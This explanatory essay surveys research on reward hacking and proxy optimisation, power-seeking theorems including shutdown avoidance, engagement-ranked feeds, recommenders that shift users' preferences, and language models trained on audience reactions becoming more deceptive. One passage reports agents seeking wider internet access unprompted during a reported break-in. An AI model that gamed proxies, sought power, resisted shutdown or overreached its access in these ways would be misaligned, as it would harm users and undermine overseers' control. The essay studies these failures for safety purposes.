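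Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases of this kind. If a proxy omits at least one attribute that utility depends on, the robot will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Their condition is, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when returns diminish. Choosing the proxy's attributes more carefully doesn't help as long as one is missing.

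Their example is a content feed whose designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and users' limited attention caps the sum of the attributes' squares at 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being extremely hard. An even split would give 5 to each attribute, for a total utility of 20. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality get about 7.07 each and the others get nothing, for a total utility of about 14.1. As the system optimized the proxy from a starting point with high diversity and well-being, utility first rose and then fell below its initial level, whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

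The model assumes that the attributes compete, but in practice they often don't. An hour spent making an explanation clearer may improve the teaching and also bring in followers. The model also assumes that the robot finishes optimizing. So the theorem applies once the improvements that help everything have run out, and a small channel with many easy improvements left may be far from that point.

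A restriction might help. A system that had to leave checking and questions unchanged would stop at the second row of the table, with a true value of 7.73. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under such a restriction, every gain in a suitably defined proxy is also a gain in utility, though they concede that protecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes is hard. They also consider changing the proxy as the system runs. At the second row, an extra hour adds about 0.32 if spent on checking and 0.20 if spent on titles, so a new proxy that counted checking and questions would move hours in the right direction for a while. The owner would have to step in again before the system took too many hours from titles, which she can do only if it changes things slowly enough for her to notice.

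### The same problem with employees

Economists encountered this problem when designing pay. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 multitask model describes an employee who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their work as a close parallel to writing reward functions for AI, since in both cases someone sets incentives for an agent whose actions they can only partly observe.

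In a small example, a teacher has eight hours to divide between practising for tests and encouraging curiosity, and the value to the school is again the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each. The teacher is happy to work the eight hours and doesn't mind how they are spent. On a fixed salary, the teacher can do as the school wishes and spend four hours on each, for a value of 4. If the school pays a bonus for test results, however small, the teacher gains by spending all eight hours on test practice, and the value drops to 2.83. The school would do better to pay no bonus, even though the test measures its own subject well.

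A language model that nobody has optimised for followers is a bit like the teacher on a salary. It puts some effort into accuracy and courtesy because earlier training made that its ordinary behaviour, and optimising it for followers acts like the bonus. The comparison suggests that when the most important things are unmeasured, an owner may get more from a system she hardly optimises than from one she optimises hard. The comparison is imperfect because teachers usually care about their pupils and will resist a bad incentive to some extent, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has no connection to human wishes except through the proxy.

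### Can a measure be impossible to game?

Going from the second row of the table to the third raised the proxy and lowered the true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy rules out every such change. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the same under the proxy. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

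J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is *unhackable* if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, though it may give both the same score.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the person who lives there. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 together. As a rule of thumb, a designer can leave details out if together they matter less than any single detail that stays in.

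These conclusions assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the safe proxy, the attic-and-bedroom reward, fails too. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 but earns 0 under this proxy. Cleaning only the attic, and only when a coin lands heads, is worth 0.5 on average and earns 0.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

A *stochastic* policy may choose its actions at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value.

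The proof relies on expected reward being linear in a policy's *visit counts*, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later visits. Expected reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. One can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and a reward function as a uniform slope across the space of points. If the proxy and the true reward slope in even slightly different directions, then from any point with room on all sides, some step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Stochastic policies always have that room, because a designer can change their probabilities slightly in any direction. The argument still works if one considers only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or only almost deterministic policies.

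The answer changes for a finite list of policies, because there are gaps between its points. Starting from the true reward, one can turn the slope gradually until a pair of policies first ties. The resulting proxy no longer distinguishes between those two policies, but it doesn't reverse the ranking of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, the only possible rankings, apart from a complete tie, are two that are the reverse of each other.

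The theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but not that the follower count is one. There may also be little room to simplify the reward. In an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that a simpler reward could give equal value to two of the four deterministic policies, but any that gave equal value to three gave equal value to all four.

For the channel, a finite list might be twelve finished scripts. The owner could check whether ranking them by followers ever put a worse lesson above a better one. A language model that writes new scripts isn't limited to such a list, because it normally picks its words at random according to its probabilities, which makes it a stochastic policy with an enormous range of behaviour.

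A short list of plans does not protect against every kind of error, however. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies systems that have the right reward but plan with an imperfect model of how the world responds. For example, a planner might measure learning perfectly but misjudge how viewers react to a difficult lesson. It could then rank the worse of two plans higher. Even with a finite set of plans, there is no general guarantee that an imperfect model can avoid this error.

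Skalse and colleagues call their definition of unhackability "arguably too strict". A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no optimiser would ever come across it. In their example, a policy that solved climate change would count against a dishwashing reward because it would do great good for a low score, though a robot is very unlikely to find such a policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes a similar objection and argues that a useful definition also needs a threshold of true reward below which behaviour counts as hacking.

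Almost every measure in use is hackable in this sense, so calling a proxy hackable doesn't help the owner tell a good one from a bad one. She needs to know how likely her system is to reach the reversed pairs and how much she loses if it does, and those depend on the shape of the errors and on how hard the system optimises. The theorem also shows that a narrow instruction, such as raising a follower count, isn't safe just because it is narrow. A narrow reward is still a proxy for everything the designer values, and over all stochastic policies it is hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the policies, limit the optimisation, or use methods that don't rely on optimising a reward.

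### Steps that help with almost any goal

Some of the paths that a follower count leaves open lead to followers only indirectly. An agent told to grow an audience can do more if it first gets a bigger advertising budget, more accounts, the password to a mailing list or a friendly contact at a newspaper. Similar resources would help an agent told to raise watch time, donations or sales. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that certain intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and continuing to operate, help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This claim is known as *instrumental convergence*.

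Most of the proposed examples are forms of power, meaning the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned that idea into a formula. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V\*(*s*) − R(*s*) ].

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward an agent can expect to collect starting from *s*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

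If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can move to any of *k* states and stay there has a power of *k*/(*k* + 1), the average of the best of *k* draws. Power is therefore 2/3 with two options and about 0.91 with ten.

Turner and colleagues use a swapping argument to show that agents will often go where the power is, which does not follow from high average power alone. They consider an agent at a fork where the options along one road include a copy of all the options along the other. If a reward function makes the road with fewer options the better choice, exchanging the rewards of the matching states makes the road with more options better. So for any set of rewards, at least half the ways of assigning them to states make the road with more options at least as good.

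Shutdown leaves an agent only one state to stay in. Suppose an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward can settle in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If we assign ten different rewards to these states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward one time in ten, and the best policy avoids shutdown the other nine times.

The agent's horizon matters a great deal because extra options are worth having only if there is time to use them. In Turner and colleagues' running example, an agent that values only the next reward (γ = 0) is equally likely to do best on either road. This gives the owner a reason to set an end date, since an agent with a week to find followers has little to gain from spending months building influence.

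Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Their counting also treats all assignments of rewards alike, although designers try to pick good ones. Seeking power is also not always optimal. In one of their examples, with random rewards, an action that leads to more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) is optimal only a third of the time.

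The later paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with a weaker one, that changing some parameter can redirect the system from one outcome to another. For most settings of the parameter, such a system ends up somewhere in the larger set of outcomes, even if it makes quite poor decisions. The result does not apply to a system that makes the same choice regardless of the parameter. A language-model agent that pursues whichever count its prompt specifies is arguably retargetable in this sense.

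*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) is about agents that have learned a goal in training and then meet a new situation. Training rewards contain no information about states that never came up in training. If shutdown was one of these states, a goal fits the rewards equally well whether it places a low or high value on shutdown. Under some assumptions, including a high discount factor, the incentive to avoid shutdown therefore remains after training.

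Philosophers have questioned how much this establishes. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) finds that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence proves a version strong enough to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the theorems build in specific assumptions about goals and environments, but thinks the basic idea contains some truth. He proves that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, it isn't clear whether a £10,000 budget or the password to a mailing list gives an agent more power until one knows what the agent wants to do. He argues that the idea is more useful for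 predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent running a video channel is far from that position.

Much of this dispute is about agents whose goals nobody knows. The channel's owner knows what goal she set, and she can see without a theorem that money and access would help the system reach it. The general argument is useful to her mainly because it suggests that switching from followers to another metric, such as watch time, would leave the incentive to acquire them in place.

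Trained systems may not act on such an incentive, but in at least one case they seem to have done so. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, said in an interview that September that the OpenAI agents had worked hard to get better internet access. They often reasoned that it would be generally useful to the group, without any specific plan to use it for cheating. Their tasks had accidentally been impossible to solve by legitimate means, which put them under unusual pressure, so the case is little evidence of how common such behaviour is. But these were trained systems, far from optimal, and they sought better access without being told to.

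## What happened when social media feeds were ranked by engagement?

Social media companies have ranked posts by users' measured reactions since the early 2010s, and billions of people now read the resulting feeds. This makes feeds the longest-running large-scale case of a system that optimises for an audience. The companies wanted roughly what the channel's owner wants: users who find the service worth their time and come back. They also had advertising to sell. Like her, they could measure only part of what they wanted. They replaced their proxies several times, and some of their reasons are on record.

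### How a feed ranks posts

People post far more than anyone can read. Users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A recommender system removes plainly illegal posts, gathers some candidates for each user and puts them in order. "Keep people entertained" is too vague an aim for that last step, because it doesn't settle which post a particular user should see next. Engineers therefore use predicted reactions:

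score = Σ *w*ₖ · P(the user has reaction *k* to the post).

A model trained on past behaviour supplies the probabilities, and the company chooses the weights *w*ₖ. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted favourite, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026).

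Suppose favourites and replies are the only two reactions. A clear explanation of fractions has a 6% chance of a favourite and a 0.1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.06 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.087. A post demanding that schools stop teaching fractions has chances of 2% and 1%, so it scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.29. With equal weights, the explanation would have scored about twice as high as the demand. Even if all four predictions are accurate, the demand ranks far higher because a reply counts 27 times as much as a favourite.

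### YouTube replaces clicks with watch time

Before 2012, YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted views. Viewers click before they know what a video contains, so a misleading title or picture could attract as many views as a good video. YouTube made fun of the results in a 2012 blog post ("Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?"). A later YouTube post describes a tennis fan who wants highlights from Wimbledon but keeps clicking on videos of people talking about the match in their bedrooms, adding a view each time.

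In March 2012 YouTube began to favour suggested videos that kept people watching, and it extended the change to search later that year. A video also got credit for the time viewers then spent on other videos. Views immediately dropped by 20%, which the company accepted. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* gives an average of 3.95 minutes per video that year, up from 3.39 in January.

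It is less clear whether people watched more in total. YouTube claimed an immediate increase, while Softpedia reported a decrease. If views fell by 20% and viewing time per video rose as much as Softpedia reported, total viewing time would have fallen by about 7%. But the two figures may cover different periods, and only YouTube had the full data.

Creators soon tried to exploit the new measure. Some made shorter videos, hoping that more viewers would finish them, and others made longer ones to collect more viewing time. YouTube warned both groups that this could backfire, because it was optimising the length of the whole viewing session.

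Watch time was also flawed, because people watch things they later regret. In the later post, a writer who spent over a decade building the recommendation system admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most viewers don't answer, so a model predicts what they would have said, and YouTube checks the predictions against answers kept out of the training data. This resembles the quiz suggested earlier for the channel, except that YouTube feeds the predicted answers back into the ranking, which makes the survey part of the proxy.

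Satisfaction is an imperfect measure too, because a viewer may give five stars to a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore pays people to assess the quality of information in videos, and trains a model to apply their judgements across the site. In 2019 it began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. It reports that Americans then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

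An earlier change that demoted tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. The ranking had apparently been producing less watch time, its own proxy, than it could have, perhaps because people clicked on lurid videos but were then less keen to return. The company produced all these figures, and outsiders can't easily check them.

The public view count has become an even weaker measure of how much people watch. A view of a full-length video used to require about 30 seconds of watching, but since 24 August 2026 YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, according to The Next Web's *YouTube view counts will rise on 24 August*. An agent told in July to raise a channel's views could have reported success in September without anyone watching more.

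### Facebook rewards reactions and comments

In 2016 Facebook gave its users five alternatives to the like: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reports from internal documents that the ranking algorithm treated each of them as worth five likes from 2017. Choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so the company assumed that the post had made a stronger impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Some staff foresaw problems early, and The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes one who warned of a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and of more spam and clickbait.

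In January 2018 Facebook announced a change to promote "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges among friends and family rather than passive viewing. The Wall Street Journal published details of the internal point system in 2021. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment earned 30. So a post with 100 likes scored 100, and a post with ten angry reactions and two long comments scored 110. The idea was sensible, since people who write to each other are usually more involved than people who tap a button, but quarrels also produce long comments.

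*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, reports that users saw more posts from friends and family, as intended, and that divisive content surged. The Journal also reported that political parties in Europe had told Facebook's researchers they were writing differently because of the change. One party estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Although the program only ranked posts, it changed what people posted because they could see which posts did well.

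*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) found that Facebook posts about political opponents drew more comments and angry reactions, both of which earned extra points in Facebook's ranking. The study is correlational, and its data can't separate the algorithm's influence from that of readers.

Nieman Lab reports that Facebook's integrity teams, which deal with harmful content, raised concerns about the amplification of anger and got mixed responses from managers. The company later reduced the weight of the angry reaction over several years, eventually to zero. This limited the spread of the posts that had worried staff, and surveys showed that users didn't like getting angry reactions.

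Some critics thought that the press had overemphasized anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all five emojis had received the extra weight. The Cato Institute added that people used "love" some 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence overall. That correction is fair, but a feed ranks individual posts against each other, so an infuriating post can still reach the top even if anger is rare across the site. If touching posts attract love and infuriating ones attract anger, the weights lift both above a useful post that attracts only likes.

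The leaked documents are good evidence of what the weights were and what employees feared, but weaker evidence of how much division the 2018 change caused, because outsiders could not compare similar users under the old and new weights.

### What Twitter users saw, and what they said they wanted

Milli and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, between two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the author's emotions and their own. For political tweets, they also judged which way the tweet leaned, whether it was hostile towards the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted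 to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
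| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed bell curves, a difference of 0.47 would make the average algorithmic tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The algorithmic tweets also made readers feel a little sadder, more anxious and happier. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to leave people happier and less angry, since pleasant feelings should bring them back. They got similar results when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets in place of the readers.

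Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm chose, so engagement was a fair guide to what they wanted. It failed for political tweets, where they preferred the chronological ones. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so a company that tracked only time spent would not have noticed the failure.

One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tested this by re-ranking each participant's roughly twenty tweets by how much the participant said they wanted to see them, then keeping the top ten. The new feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common as before.

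Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. Choosing the less hostile tweets when there was a tie reduced hostility without favouring the reader's own side. The pool was also tiny, and about half of it came from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. Seeing less of the other side may not be bad for people. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review, cites a field experiment on Twitter in which polarisation rose after people read posts by the opposing party's opinion leaders.

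The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than American Twitter users in general, and the audit captured each feed at a single moment. The chronological baseline isn't entirely neutral, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them.

Epstein and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the gap between what people want and what they get. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed broadly matched their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts correlated slightly negatively with them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure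 for Republicans was slightly positive.

Favourites and reposts matched people's values quite well. Replies matched them much less well, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly against their values, presumably because people often reply to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but if each counted 27 times as much as any other reaction, they would supply about two-thirds of the total score. The evidence for this explanation is thin because it rests on 961 reactions from 149 people. Testing it would require changing the weight on replies and measuring the effect.

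### Making users easier to please

So far the ranking system has had to work with whatever tastes its users bring. It can also raise engagement by changing those tastes.

Suppose a system recommends lessons and videos of people quarrelling, and a viewer watches 50% of the lessons and, at first, 30% of the quarrels. Each quarrel recommended makes her five percentage points more likely to watch the next one, up to a limit of 90%. A system that looks only one recommendation ahead always picks a lesson. Over nine recommendations, either kind of video brings an average of 4.5 views. Over a hundred, lessons bring 50 views and quarrels about 86. A system that plans that far ahead will accept fewer views at first to get more later. By then the viewer prefers quarrels, so anyone who checks her recent behaviour will conclude that the recommendations suit her.

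Reinforcement learning can find such strategies because it credits early actions with later rewards. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this one user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). They drew a causal diagram in which recommendations affect preferences and preferences affect later clicks. They then trained a recommender on simulated users of a media feed, using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. The recommender learned to polarise the users with its early recommendations so that its later ones would succeed more reliably, although nothing in its instructions mentioned polarisation.

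Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that remedies for other kinds of tampering don't carry over to this one. One possible reason is that an engineer can lock an agent out of the program that counts its reward, but a recommender has to show things to users, and what people see affects what they like.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, who also worked on the Twitter audit, and his colleagues proposed a way to detect such shifts before a system goes live. They model how preferences respond to recommendations, then use the model to predict how a new policy would change users' preferences. People's tastes change anyway, so it is hard to decide which shifts are acceptable. Carroll and his colleagues judge a policy's recommendations by the preferences users had at the start, and by the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations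 had been random. Training can then penalise a policy that scores badly by either standard. The quarrel feed, for instance, eventually scores 90% by the viewer's new tastes but only 30% by her old ones.

In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, the penalised systems stayed much closer to the shifts the researchers had defined as safe. A designer still has to supply a theory of how users choose, and they acknowledge that there is no ground truth for human preferences. Their starting-point test would also be awkward for an educational channel, because a pupil who comes to love mathematics through good recommendations has moved away from his initial tastes.

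This work shows what an ordinary learning algorithm will do if users can be influenced in the assumed way. It does not establish how easily real people can be influenced, and neither paper documents a commercial feed following such a strategy.

### Do feeds change people's politics?

The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and the platforms' owner, Meta. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting users to a chronological feed and followed them for three months. The researchers had expected the change of feed to reduce polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

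Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time than the average US user, compared with 37% more for those with the chronological feed, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. On the chronological feed, people saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. The chronological feed didn't significantly change how far apart people's opinions were or how they felt about the other party. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), showed people less content from politically like-minded sources, but this didn't reduce polarisation either.

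These results count against the simple claim that a ranked feed steadily makes its readers hate the other party. They are weaker evidence about what would happen over many years without any ranking by engagement. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effects on people's feelings about the other party at under 0.03 standard deviations, while polarisation nationwide grew by 1.1. Even if ranked feeds had caused all of that growth at a steady rate over ten years, three months would account for less than 0.03. The experiments were therefore too small to test the theory, though the Institute sees other reasons to doubt it.

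The comparison also had a problem, because Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes reduced misinformation in the group with the ranked feed. Courthouse News reported Meta's reply that it had been open about the changes. The objection mainly concerns the finding on untrustworthy content, where the ranked feed may have looked better than it usually was.

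Later experiments did not need a platform's cooperation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; a version appeared in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. Such posts made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed. For a week, the extension moved these posts lower in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' feeds.

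On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American society. Both estimates are uncertain (the first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06), and nobody knows how long the effects last. Neither change significantly affected reposts, favourites or time spent, so a platform might be able to reduce this harm without losing much engagement. Hostile posts didn't attract more engagement than moderate political ones, but political posts attracted more than other posts and a third of them were hostile, so ranking by engagement could spread hostility by promoting politics.

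Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching X's feed ranking on and off. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Turning the ranking off for people who were used to it changed none of the political attitudes they measured, much as on Facebook. But after switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one, 25.2% of users came to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switch also made users' policy priorities and views on the war in Ukraine more conservative, but did not change their feelings about the two parties.

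The accounts people followed seem to be part of the explanation. Users who were new to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. Even with the ranking off, their feeds would then contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched. An experiment that only turns the ranking off can miss this, because participants still follow the accounts the algorithm led them to. The 2020 results are therefore weaker evidence that feeds have no political effect. However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways nobody measured. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that X's algorithm depends on its owner's preferences, so engagement may not be the only reason it promoted conservative posts.

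The change in accounts is the closest this evidence comes to an observed preference shift, since the feed altered what users later chose to see. But it doesn't show that the algorithm, like the simulated recommenders, promoted those accounts because of their effect on later behaviour.

Some division may arise even without a ranking algorithm. In 2025 Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam built a minimal platform on which language models, each playing a person with given political views, could post, repost and follow one another. It had no algorithm to personalise the feed, yet the simulated users formed partisan groups, a few accounts got most of the attention, and posts from the more extreme users spread furthest. Six proposed remedies, including a chronological feed, brought modest improvements at best. The models were presumably trained on a great deal of real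 social media, so they may be reproducing its patterns, and their behaviour is a poor guide to how strong the effect would be among people. But the mechanism is plausible, because users who repost whatever provokes them are already selecting posts by engagement, and would still do so if a platform switched its ranking off.

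## What do language models learn when they are trained to win an audience?

A language model trained on an audience's reactions writes its own posts, whereas a feed chooses among posts that people have written. Researchers have studied such training with simulated audiences, where they can check every output. Meta and OpenAI have tried versions of it with their chatbots' users.

### Competing for simulated customers, voters and readers

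In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches from descriptions of electronics products, campaign speeches from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote down some thoughts about them and picked one.

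El and Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and the losing message is discarded. *Text feedback* does the same but also trains the model to predict what each character thought. They then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task, and used GPT-4o, a larger model, to check the messages for five kinds of problem.

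In the table, "extra wins" are how many percentage points above 50% the trained model's win rate was against its untrained version. The other rows give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: extra wins | – | 0.08 | 0.52 | – | 6.26 | 5.93 |
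| Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: extra wins | – | 2.41 | 3.04 | – | 4.16 | 4.87 |
| Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media: extra wins | – | 5.44 | 7.51 | – | 2.82 | 2.43 |
| Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

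The most striking result came from Qwen on social media. After training with text feedback, it won 57.5% of the choices, and its rate of disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. This is the 188.6% increase cited in the abstract.

On the same task, Llama also won more often after training, but its disinformation fell, by 14.7% with one method and 28.9% with the other. The two models' disinformation rates started far apart and ended close together, at 4.79% and 5.53% with text feedback. Perhaps the simulated readers liked a certain amount of numerical detail and training moved both models towards it, though two models are too few to tell.

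The abstract also mixes results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share is Llama's, while the increases in disinformation (22.3%) and populism (12.5%) come from a Qwen run that gained 2.4 points. In the Llama run, disinformation rose by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%, so the abstract understates the disinformation that accompanied the 4.9% gain and overstates the populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same run. The reported increases in sales and votes are extra wins in head-to-head choices.

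### How solid is the bargain?

In 18 of the table's 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version, the trained model shows more problems. Many of the changes are tiny. Qwen's misrepresentation with rejection fine-tuning rose from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, and the model became almost no better at winning over its audience. The error ranges that El and Zou report come from running the GPT-4o check three times, so they don't account for chance variation in which products came up or how a training run went. If we treat each model's 1,024 outputs as independent samples, only the two increases in Qwen's social media disinformation are clearly too large to be chance. The agreement among so many comparisons is still some evidence that training increases these problems, but the comparisons aren't independent, since they share an audience and a pair of starting models.

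"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked for numbers or statistics that did not appear in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the figure as 80. A correct figure that the model added from elsewhere would count as disinformation, but a false claim without a number would not. The populism check covered phrases such as "take back". El and Zou argue that such language oversimplifies issues and sets groups against each other, but a candidate might reasonably want it.

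They compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 20 messages for each kind of problem. The two mostly agreed, except on unsafe encouragement, where GPT-4o missed four of the ten cases that a person had flagged. Ten harmless messages per problem are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, and most of the problems are no more common than that.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. On social media, disinformation rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three runs. El and Zou conclude that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and on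 the kind of problem.

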